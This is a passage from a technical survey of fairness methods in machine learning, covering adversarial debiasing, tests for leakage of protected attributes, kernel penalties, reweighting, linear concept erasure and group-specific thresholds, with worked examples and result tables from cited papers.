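Several newer methods adjust the fairness strength during training so that developers don't have to search for it. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, 2026) combines this with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which has an adjustable smooth curve on each connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. The paper proves that, on a bounded range of inputs, small changes in the input cause only limited changes in the network's output and its slope, and argues that this makes adversarial training more stable.

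Their algorithm first trains the adversary on the frozen main network. After each epoch of the main network's training, it calculates $p$, the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, and compares it with a target $\tau$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\alpha + \eta\,\frac{\tau - p}{\tau},\ 0.1,\ 1.0\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the strength changes, and "clip" keeps it between 0.1 and 1. With a target of 0.9, a current ratio of 0.72 and $\eta = 0.5$, the strength would rise by 0.1.

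The tests used 4,442 and 26,243 applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. The protected attributes were low income and being the first in the family to attend college. The table compares the new method with adversarial training of an ordinary network, using the same optimiser.

| Data and network | Accuracy | Ratio, income | Ratio, first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
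| Smaller set, ordinary | 70.2% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Smaller set, new | 74.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Larger set, ordinary | 77.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Larger set, new | 82.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The new method was more accurate on both datasets, but fairer only on the larger one. Even that result is doubtful, because the paper reports that one group's rate is 99.25% of the other's, which allows a gap of at most 0.75 points, but also reports a gap of 3.2 points for the same model. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague credit much of the improvement to the adaptive strength, but their comparison also changes the network. The training loss still had pronounced spikes. As written, the algorithm doesn't update the adversary while the main network trains against it, so the adversary can quickly fall out of date.

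*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) uses a similar rule for recognising emotions in speech. It measures the gap on separate development data and lets the strength fall to zero, because a fixed strength is often too high early in training. Both rules depend on a higher strength producing a smaller gap, a relationship that *FFB* did not find for AdvDebias. Where this relationship does not hold, the rules will keep raising the strength until it reaches the upper limit.

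In another approach, used in *ALDER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), both networks take a trial step, calculate their gradients at the new point, and then use those gradients to update from where they started. In the two-weight game with a step size of 0.1, a basic version of this method shrinks the distance from the balance point to about 8% of its original value in 500 steps, whereas ordinary simultaneous updates increase it twelvefold.

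The full method also handles constraints. Its test on Adult follows the 2018 adversarial design and limits the adversary's loss to 0.69, so the main network can't gain by making the adversary very wrong. The proof covers adversaries whose loss is convex in their own weights, such as logistic regression, but not adversaries with hidden layers. It shows that the method gets close to a stationary point, where gradient steps no longer change either network. Halving the permitted error can take up to 16 times as many steps.

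The experiments measured how quickly the optimiser approached a stationary point, not how fair the resulting model was. On Adult, *ALDER* performed about as well as an older algorithm. Reaching a stationary point also does not guarantee a fair model. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), which uses an adversary in a recommendation system, describes its fair equilibrium as only local because neural networks can have many stationary points.

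## How much protected information remains after training

Delobelle and colleagues found that an adversary can fail to predict race during training even though the finished model still reveals it, so developers need to test the finished model separately.

### The leakage test

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the finished encoder so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run people with known protected attributes through it and store their representations.
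3. Train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the stored representations.
4. Measure the attacker's accuracy on other people, and compare it with always guessing the largest group.

With two groups of equal size, chance accuracy is 50%. An accuracy well below 50% is also a sign of leakage, because reversing every guess would bring it well above 50%.

Edwards and Storkey's bound implies that the best possible attacker's accuracy also limits how unfair a later model could be. If that attacker correctly classifies 56% of each group, no decision rule based on the representation can make the groups' approval rates differ by more than 12 percentage points. But a developer can't be sure they have found the best attacker, so the test can prove only that information remains, not that it is all gone.

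For equalised odds, the developer has to test the attacker separately among people with the same task label, because the label alone partly predicts the group. In the earlier lending example, an attacker given only the repayment label could predict group A for people who would repay and group B for everyone else, and be right 65% of the time.

### A perfect score in training, and leakage afterwards

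In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this test on tweets. For race, they used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, from a collection whose creators had inferred race from each author's location and wording. For age and gender, they used 160,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, from a collection of tweets by 436 people, labeled using their LinkedIn profiles.

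The main network predicted either the sentiment (positive or negative) of an emoji deleted from a tweet, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Each dataset was balanced so that the task label did not help predict the protected attribute. The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, and training used gradient reversal. The adversary and the attacker had the same design, with one hidden layer of 300 units.

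| Task and protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

During training, the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case, including 49.0% for race on the emoji task. A developer who looked only at these figures would have concluded that the representation contained no protected information. Adversarial training removed only some of it. For race on the emoji task, the attacker's advantage over chance fell by more than half, but for gender it fell by only about a sixth.

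With 10,000 test tweets, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so chance can't explain these results. The attacker did even better on 166,000 tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training, identifying race 59.7% of the time.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested attackers on the same tweets used to train the encoder, the attackers still predicted race with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalize to new tweets. They found that rare words partly explained it. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained less frequent words, whose vectors may have had too few updates during training to lose their link with one group.

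They also tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker, whose size was fixed at 300 units. The race results are from the emoji task, and the gender and age results are from the mention task.

| Adversary used in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, 300 units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
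| Three, 300 units each | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Five, 300 units each | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

The largest adversary left less information about gender, but slightly more about age than training with no adversary. Five adversaries removed more information than one did for all three attributes, though no setting removed all of it. With ten adversaries, the main network could not learn its task, possibly because Elazar and Goldberg added up the adversaries' losses, which made the fairness term about ten times as strong. A single adversary with five times the usual strength also stopped the main network from learning the emoji task.

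More information about race remained when the training data linked race to the task label, as real data often does. Elazar and Goldberg used data in which 80% of the tweets in one emoji class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% after ordinary training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. With larger single adversaries, it was higher than with the standard one, between 63.8% and 69.4%.

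### Several adversaries that have to differ

Several adversaries add little if they all learn to detect the same pattern. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty for similarity. Let $h_i$ be a table of adversary $i$'s hidden values, with one row per person in the batch and one column per hidden unit. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert h_i^{\top} h_j \rVert_F^2$$

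For each pair of units, one from each adversary, the product $h_i^{\top} h_j$ multiplies the two units' values for each person and adds up the results. The penalty then squares these sums and adds them together. For example, suppose two adversaries have one unit each and the batch has four people. If both units have the values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the sum is 4, which adds 16 to the penalty. If the second unit has the values $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ instead, the sum is 0. The two units are then orthogonal, and each separates the four people differently.

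The test used the happy-or-sad tweets described earlier. Race correlated with mood in the training data but not in the test data. DeepMoji, a frozen pretrained language model, turned each tweet into a vector, which two trainable layers then processed. The attacker was a linear classifier, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
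|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three with the penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The penalty made the decisions fairer and halved how much the gap varied between runs. It removed almost no information about race from the hidden layer, from which an attacker could still identify race about 84% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested gives meaningful privacy.

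They report no timings but found that using more than three adversaries added computation without much benefit. Each adversary has about 143,000 weights, so three together have more than half as many weights as the main network's trainable layers. The penalty also compares every pair of adversaries, and there are 3 pairs with three adversaries but 28 with eight. For each person in the batch, comparing one pair takes nearly half as many multiplications as a forward pass through one adversary. In the same researchers' later timings on the tweets, described above, training with several adversaries took about three times as long as training with one. The penalty's strength is another setting to tune.

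### What complete removal would cost

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if adversarial training removes all protected information, the main network must make a minimum number of errors when the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive task label.

The proof starts from one group. If 60 of 100 people would repay and the lender approves only 45, at least 15 of its decisions are wrong. A group's error rate is therefore never lower than the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. Demographic parity forces both groups to have the same approval rate, which can't match two different base rates. For the lender with base rates of 60% and 30%, the minimum is as follows:

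| Approval rate in both groups | Fewest errors per 100 in A | Fewest errors per 100 in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 45% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 60% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Approval rates below 30% or above 60% make the sum larger. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the base rates and $\Delta$ is the remaining gap in approval rates, the two groups' error rates satisfy

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\geq\; |p_0 - p_1| - \Delta$$

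The same inequality holds if $\Delta$ is the largest gap that any classifier could produce from the representation, which connects it to the leakage test. If the best attacker correctly identifies members of each group 56% of the time, that gap is 12 points, and the lender's two error rates must add up to at least 18 points.

Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If group B makes up 10% of applicants and the lender approves 60% of each group, its overall error rate could be as low as 3%, but it would make the wrong decision for 30% of group B.

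Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Their adversary took the last hidden layer as input.

| Fairness strength | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
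| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

At a strength of 5, most of the gap was gone and the overall error had risen by less than one point. Raising the strength from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and removed almost none of the remaining gap. The results fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because even with perfect parity the bound on Adult is only 19.7 points, and the model without an adversary already had a higher error than that.

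The bound doesn't apply to equalised odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies because approval rates can differ when base rates do. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved that if representations have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same task label, the lower bound falls to zero. They also proved that the gap in approval rates is then no larger than the gap in base rates. Their method uses two adversaries, one for each value of the task label. A lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the more imbalanced of their two datasets, only their method equalised the groups' error rates, and it lost accuracy in doing so.

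### When the attribute nearly determines the task label

Removing the protected attribute becomes self-defeating if it is almost the same thing as the task label. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, put a limit on this using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $R$ is the representation, then

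$$I(R;Y) \;\leq\; I(R;Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The left side is the information the representation contains about the task label. Part of that can come from its information about the protected attribute. The rest can't exceed $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the task label that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute determines the label, $H(Y \mid Z)$ is zero, so a representation without protected information is useless for the task.

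The limit hardly matters when the association between $Y$ and $Z$ is moderate. With base rates of 60% and 30% in groups of equal size, $H(Y)$ is 0.688 and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is 0.642, so a representation free of protected information could still hold up to 93% of the information about repayment. With a stronger association, such as base rates of 95% and 5%, it could hold at most 29%.

Li and colleagues tested six methods for removing an attribute, most of which do not use an ordinary adversary. In one test, models had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute. The training set contained only blond women and men who weren't blond, while the test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair colour. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 66.1%, and the six methods gave between 63.2% and 66.8%. When sex fully determined income in the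 Adult training data, ordinary training and all six methods were right about fewer than 2% of the people who broke that pattern. Each method began to beat ordinary training once the association was weak enough.

It is less clear how often real data comes close to this extreme. Gender and makeup are very strongly associated in the celebrity photographs, where 66% of women and 0.3% of men wear heavy makeup. Li and colleagues also cite a study of HIV diagnosis from brain scans, in which the patients averaged 51 years old and the comparison group 45. But ages varied so much within each group that the two groups' ages must have overlapped heavily, so age could not have come close to determining the diagnosis.

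Adversarial training works better when the link between the protected attribute and the label is moderate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the link between dialect and mood in the training tweets, with 20% to 80% of the happy tweets in African American English. When there were equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the results barely changed across this range, whether training used one adversary or several diverse ones. Even at 80%, $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about mood once dialect is known, is 0.50, compared with 0.69 when the two are unrelated. When 90% of the tweets were happy, the results of both adversarial methods depended more on the strength of the link.

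Data from outside the training set can help with extreme associations. In *SABAF* (2023), Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues train a filter that changes the input. An encoder compresses a photograph, and a decoder rebuilds it with a neutral value in place of the person's sex. One network estimates how much the compressed version reveals about sex, another predicts sex from the filtered photograph, and a third compares filtered photographs with real ones to preserve other details. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the filtered photographs.

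The filter can learn from extra data that has protected labels but no task labels. The table gives accuracy on the balanced tests after training on the extreme data.

| Training | Blond hair | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 50.6% |
| Filter without extra data | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Filter with extra data | 71.5% | 74.9% |

Without the extra data, the filter was no better than ordinary training. With it, the mutual information between the representation and sex fell from 0.69 to 0.45 on the income task, but much of the protected information remained. The extra income data was unusually suitable because it came from the original balanced training set. Li and colleagues say that existing methods can't directly use data without task labels. An adversary trained on a separate sample, like Beutel and colleagues' adversary, could use such data when the goal is demographic parity, but the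 experiments did not test one.

### Do better-hidden attributes make decisions fairer?

If no protected information remained, every decision based on the representation would satisfy demographic parity. Removing only some of the information doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with fairness for ordinary training and seven other methods, on the happy-or-sad tweets and on biographies labelled with 28 professions. The protected attribute was dialect for the tweets and gender for the biographies. They measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates, combined across classes, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows five of the eight methods.

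| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: attacker | Biographies: gap | Biographies: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 9.6 points | 78.8% | 9.4 points | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 9.4 points | 88.4% | 10.5 points | 98.0% |
| Gate | 9.9 points | 100.0% | 9.6 points | 100.0% |
| Contrastive | 11.9 points | 54.2% | 15.7 points | 76.3% |

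Gate adds the protected attribute to the representation and trains on balanced data. An attacker could always recover the attribute from this representation, yet Gate's decisions were about as fair as the adversarial method's. FairBatch, which changes how often training uses examples from each group, left leakage unchanged but still closed most of the gap on the tweets. The contrastive method pulls together the representations of people with the same task label and mixes those of different groups. It hid the attribute best on both tasks, but on the biographies its decisions were no fairer than those of ordinary training.

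The trainable layers can evidently discard most of what the frozen DeepMoji model reveals about dialect, although adversarial training didn't achieve this. The contrastive method used the same frozen model on the tweets, and its attacker reached only 54.2%. This is evidence against Han and colleagues' argument that developers would need to retrain DeepMoji to have any chance of removing the information. They had partly blamed the frozen model for how much information the adversaries left in the hidden layer.

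Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between hiding the attribute and making fair decisions, which was 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. These figures are less informative than the table because they come from random draws around the results of only five groups of methods. Gate's results alone show that fair decisions don't require a representation free of protected information.

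The mismatch arises partly because the attacker is tested on all classes together, while the gap compares people within one class. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, an attacker could not predict sex from a hidden value across both professions combined, even though that value identified everyone's sex within each profession. The output layer may also not use protected information that an attacker can use.

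In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) extend the point to association bias, the links inside language models between protected groups and loaded terms, such as slurs or prestigious job titles. They show that the strength of these links can be independent of how equally well a model performs for different groups, and argue that this should not be surprising.

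The right test therefore depends on how the organisation will use the model. If only the model's decisions matter, the gap in those decisions between groups is the relevant measure. Leakage matters if the organisation will share the representations or reuse them for tasks it hasn't chosen yet.

### A guarantee for later uses

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, from October 2025, turns the leakage test into a condition for releasing an encoder. The user chooses a maximum gap $\varepsilon$ and a permitted probability of failure $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method, called FRG, either returns an encoder for which no later classifier can have a demographic parity gap above $\varepsilon$, or returns "No Solution Found". It works as follows:

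1. FRG sets aside part of the training data for a final test.
2. It trains an encoder on the rest, with a penalty if the encoder seems likely to fail that test. An adversary that gets a few updates at a time helps to estimate this.
3. It freezes the encoder and trains an attacker on the representations.
4. It measures the attacker's gap on the data set aside and calculates an upper confidence limit.
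5. If the limit is at most $\varepsilon$, it returns the encoder. If not, it returns no solution.

FRG doesn't try another encoder after a failure, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

The amount of test data can determine whether an encoder passes. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 points, $\delta$ is 10%, and the attacker predicts "group 1" for 53% of group 1 and 47% of group 0, a measured gap of 6 points. With 500 people per group, the upper limit on the gap is about 11 points and the encoder fails, but with 5,000 per group the limit falls to about 7.6 points and it passes.

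The experiments used the Adult dataset, a set of health records, and census data from California, with $\delta$ at 10% and 20 training runs per setting. FRG kept the gap within $\varepsilon$ in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the six competing methods, including LAFTR, exceeded the limit more often, especially when the limit was small or the later task was to predict the protected attribute. One competitor, FARE, also stayed within the limits reliably, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$. Among the methods that stayed within the limits, FRG tended to predict the task labels best. Twenty runs are a rough check, because a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing no more than twice.

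The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The data must be independent samples from the population on which people will use the encoder, and the test sample must be large enough for the confidence limit to be accurate. The attacker must also be the best possible one, but FRG only approximates it with a trained network. If a stronger attacker exists, the true gap could exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$. Mathematical limits that need no attacker are too loose to be useful, according to the paper.

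FRG can also cover equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it then needs the task labels, so the guarantee no longer extends to unspecified tasks. The paper's encoder also takes the protected attribute as an input, so an organisation using it in this form would need to know the attribute of every new person.

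## Methods that need no second network, compared on cost and labels

A fixed formula in the training loss can sometimes replace the adversary. Other methods keep the loss unchanged and modify the data, the finished representation or the final decisions.

### Penalties computed on each batch

The simplest formula is the gap between the two groups' mean scores. If a batch contains $n_0$ people from group 0 and $n_1$ from group 1, training minimises

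$$L_P + \lambda\,\Big|\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0}\hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1}\hat{Y}_i\Big|$$

For equal opportunity, the sums include only people with the chosen task label. The penalty needs no extra passes through the main network. Jiang and colleagues timed one such penalty and found that it added only about 6% to training time.

This penalty cannot distinguish a group whose members all score 0.5 from one split equally between 0.2 and 0.8, because both groups average 0.5. A very simple adversary has the same limitation.

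Kernel penalties compare whole distributions. A kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are, for example $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within groups to similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{00} + \overline{k}_{11} - 2\,\overline{k}_{01}$$

Here $\overline{k}_{01}$ is the average similarity between a member of group 0 and a member of group 1, and the other two terms are the average similarities within each group. In the example above, with two people per group and $\sigma = 0.3$, this gives $1 + 0.57 - 2 \times 0.61 \approx 0.35$, so the penalty detects the difference.

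The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also applies a kernel to the protected attribute, so it can handle categories or exact ages. For a batch of $B$ people,

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{B^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{B}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

$K$ is a table of similarities between every pair of scores, $L$ is the same table for the protected attribute, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when people with similar attributes tend to have similar scores. If there are two groups, and $L$ is 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals $2(p_0p_1)^2\,\text{MMD}^2$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the batch. The same difference in scores therefore produces a much smaller penalty when one group is small. With shares of 10% and 90%, the penalty is about an eighth of its size with equal groups.

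All these penalties need large batches. If a group makes up 10% of the data, a batch of 32 has about three of its members on average, and one batch in 29 has none. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between group means in a batch of 32 will typically be about 0.15 by chance, even when the model is perfectly fair. In a batch of 1,000 it will be about 0.025. Kernel penalties also pick up chance differences, and the number of pairs they compare grows with the square of the batch size, from 65,536 for 256 people to about a million for 1,024.

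Enforcing equalised odds leaves even fewer people to compare in each batch. In *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*, Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024) divide each batch by group and task label, and apply the MMD within each label. Two sexes, two age groups and two task labels make eight cells, so a batch of 64 averages eight people per cell.

### How penalties compare with an adversary

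*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, which reported the weak adversarial results on Adult described earlier, also tested penalties on that dataset. Its own penalty uses the same three averages as the MMD but compares their logarithms. The protected attribute is gender, and each figure is an average.

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
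| Adversary | 81.6% | 16.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 points | 17.5 points |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

Every penalty did better than the adversary on demographic parity and accuracy, but the mean-gap, MMD and HSIC penalties more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty closed both the parity and equal opportunity gaps, though it is the paper's own method, so the result needs an independent test. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, the parity gap was 2.2 points with HSIC and 8.7 with the mean-gap penalty.

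In *FFB*, the benchmark of 45,079 runs, Han and colleagues also found that HSIC gave the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness. It did best on tabular data and less well on images.

An adversary can still reduce unfairness more than HSIC on images. Chung and colleagues compared methods on six tasks using photographs of celebrities, with sex or age as the protected attribute. Their measure of unfairness under equalised odds averaged 18.1 with ordinary training, 12.9 with HSIC and 10.2 with an adversarial method called LNL. LNL was less accurate than HSIC, at 80.1% against 82.3%. The MMD penalty did best, with unfairness of 3.2 and accuracy of 82.5%. Chung and colleagues designed that penalty, and took the results for LNL from an earlier paper.

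Developers can also apply a kernel penalty to a hidden layer. But a fixed kernel measures overall distance across the layer's values, and when there are hundreds, a pattern in a few of them may barely change that distance, whereas an adversary can learn which values matter.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. To remove the link between group and task label, a developer can give each person with label $y$ in group $g$ the weight

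$$w_{y,g} = \frac{n_y}{G\,n_{y,g}}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of people with that label, $n_{y,g}$ is the number of them in group $g$, and $G$ is the number of groups. The earlier lender had 60 repayers in group A and 30 in group B, out of 100 people in each. The repayers get weights of $90/(2 \times 60) = 0.75$ and $90/(2 \times 30) = 1.5$. Those who did not repay get 1.375 in A and 0.79 in B. Each group then has a total weight of 45 for repayers and 55 for everyone else, so group membership no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data.

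Resampling does the same by changing how often each example appears. The lender could keep 30 repayers and 40 non-repayers from each group, but would have to discard 60 of its 200 examples.

Reweighting needs the task label and the protected label for every example it reweights, but no protected labels at prediction time. It works with any model that accepts example weights, including a single decision tree. Calculating the weights requires one count of the examples with each combination of labels. Continuous labels can't be counted this way, so *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighting to continuous task labels by estimating densities instead.

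In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues compared balanced training with an adversary on the happy-or-sad tweets and the biographies:

| Training | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.0 points | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Balanced | 74.0% | 21.5 points | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 22.2 points | 81.1% | 12.7 points |

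Balanced training did about as well as adversarial training on the tweets, and was fairer but less accurate on the biographies. It took 20% to 30% less time than ordinary training, while adversarial training took longer than ordinary training on both tasks.

The effect of reweighting depends on which groups are given equal weight. On the biographies, giving men and women equal total weight regardless of profession only reduced the gap from 16.0 to 15.6 points. Giving all 56 combinations of profession and gender equal weight reduced it to 7.4 points, but accuracy dropped to 74.7% because rare professions then counted as much as common ones.

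Saini, Hernandez and Wong (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used a genetic algorithm to search for better weights on eleven datasets. The evolved weights could give better trade-offs than equal weights or weights calculated from the data, but the benefit depended strongly on the fairness objective. The search also loses much of reweighting's computational advantage, because it has to train models to evaluate the candidate weights.

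Reweighting is not designed to hide the protected attribute, and the related method FairBatch left leakage of that attribute unchanged in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. Reweighting is therefore a poor choice for a representation an organisation plans to share.

### Erasing a linear direction

If a model is already trained, a developer can edit its representation instead. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

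Each round of INLP discards information, some of it useful. In *Balancing out Bias*, INLP cut the gap on the biographies to 6.7 points, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.5%. On the tweets, it reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. It took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on the biographies and 14 times as long on the tweets.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a person's group from a representation exactly when every group has the same mean vector. Among linear edits that equalise the means, the method chooses the one that changes the representation least. For two groups, if $\delta$ is the difference between their means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the edit is

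$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Suppose two hidden values each have a variance of 2, their covariance is 1, and the group means differ only in the first value. The formula replaces the first value with $\mu_1 + 0.5(x_2-\mu_2)$, its best linear estimate from the second. Setting the first value to a constant would also equalise the means but discard more information.

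Fitting the eraser requires protected labels but no task labels, and it takes one pass through the data to collect means and covariances. For $k$ categories, it removes at most $k-1$ directions. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the part-of-speech information. The formula also works for continuous attributes, but the guarantee then covers only linear predictions judged by squared error.

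The eraser stays in the model and runs for every prediction, but it doesn't require the person's protected attribute. For two groups and one of BERT's 768-value vectors, it adds about 1,500 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the billions BERT performs.

*LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT representations of biographies reduced the gap in true positive rates from 19.8 points to 8.4 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 15.8 points and accuracy to 78.1%. An organisation that receives the vectors will normally fit its own classifier, so the 15.8-point gap is more relevant for reuse.

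In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result that helps to explain this. If the protected attribute and the task label are related, the groups cannot have equal means both overall and within each task label, unless the representation loses all its linear information about the task. In the lending example, group A has the higher repayment rate. Suppose a hidden value is higher on average for repayers. If repayers had the same average in both groups, and so did non-repayers, group A's overall average would be higher. For the overall averages to be equal, the groups' averages must therefore differ among repayers, non-repayers or both.

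The more serious limit is that nonlinear attackers can still recover the erased attribute. He and colleagues applied the method to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of celebrities, then tried to recover the erased attribute on new photographs. Linear attackers had average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, close to the chance level of 0.5. Attackers with hidden layers reached 0.863 to 0.903.

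Linear classifiers for the intended task can also perform much worse after erasure. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased information about whether a chest tube was present, which is common in patients with a collapsed lung. A linear classifier's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while the AUC of a network with hidden layers fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. A version of the eraser that equalises means within each diagnosis kept the linear AUC at 0.865. Fitting this version requires both tube and diagnosis labels, and it hid the tube from attackers no better than the original eraser.

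Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, also leave the encoder unchanged and retrain only the final layers. Each training input is the average of the representations of two people with the same task label but different protected attributes. This discourages the final layers from using the protected attribute, but the attribute can still be inferred from the representation.

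### Separate thresholds for each group

Threshold adjustment, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, is applied to the scores of a trained model. For demographic parity with a 45% approval rate, a lender sets each group's threshold at the score that 45% of its members exceed. Equalised odds may require choosing between thresholds at random. Suppose group A's threshold approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers. For group B, one threshold approves 70% and 10%, and a lower one approves 90% and 30%. Using each of B's thresholds with equal probability gives 80% and 20% on average, which matches group A.

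Setting a separate decision threshold for each group takes little more computation than sorting the scores, and it works with any model that produces them. The developer needs protected labels for a calibration sample, and equalised odds also requires task labels for that sample. The developer must also know the group of every new applicant, which US lenders generally may not ask for. A continuous attribute must be divided into bands, and the method leaves the model's representation unchanged.

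*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's post-processing adjustment in eight evaluations with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, but not neural networks. Adjustment reduced the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was originally above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5 points.

Many of the failures came from measuring gaps on small groups. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data raised the number of successes from 9 to 13. The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Its gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3 when Narla chose thresholds on the training data, which the forest had fitted perfectly. With thresholds chosen on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Large neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly,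 so they probably need thresholds chosen on held-out data too.

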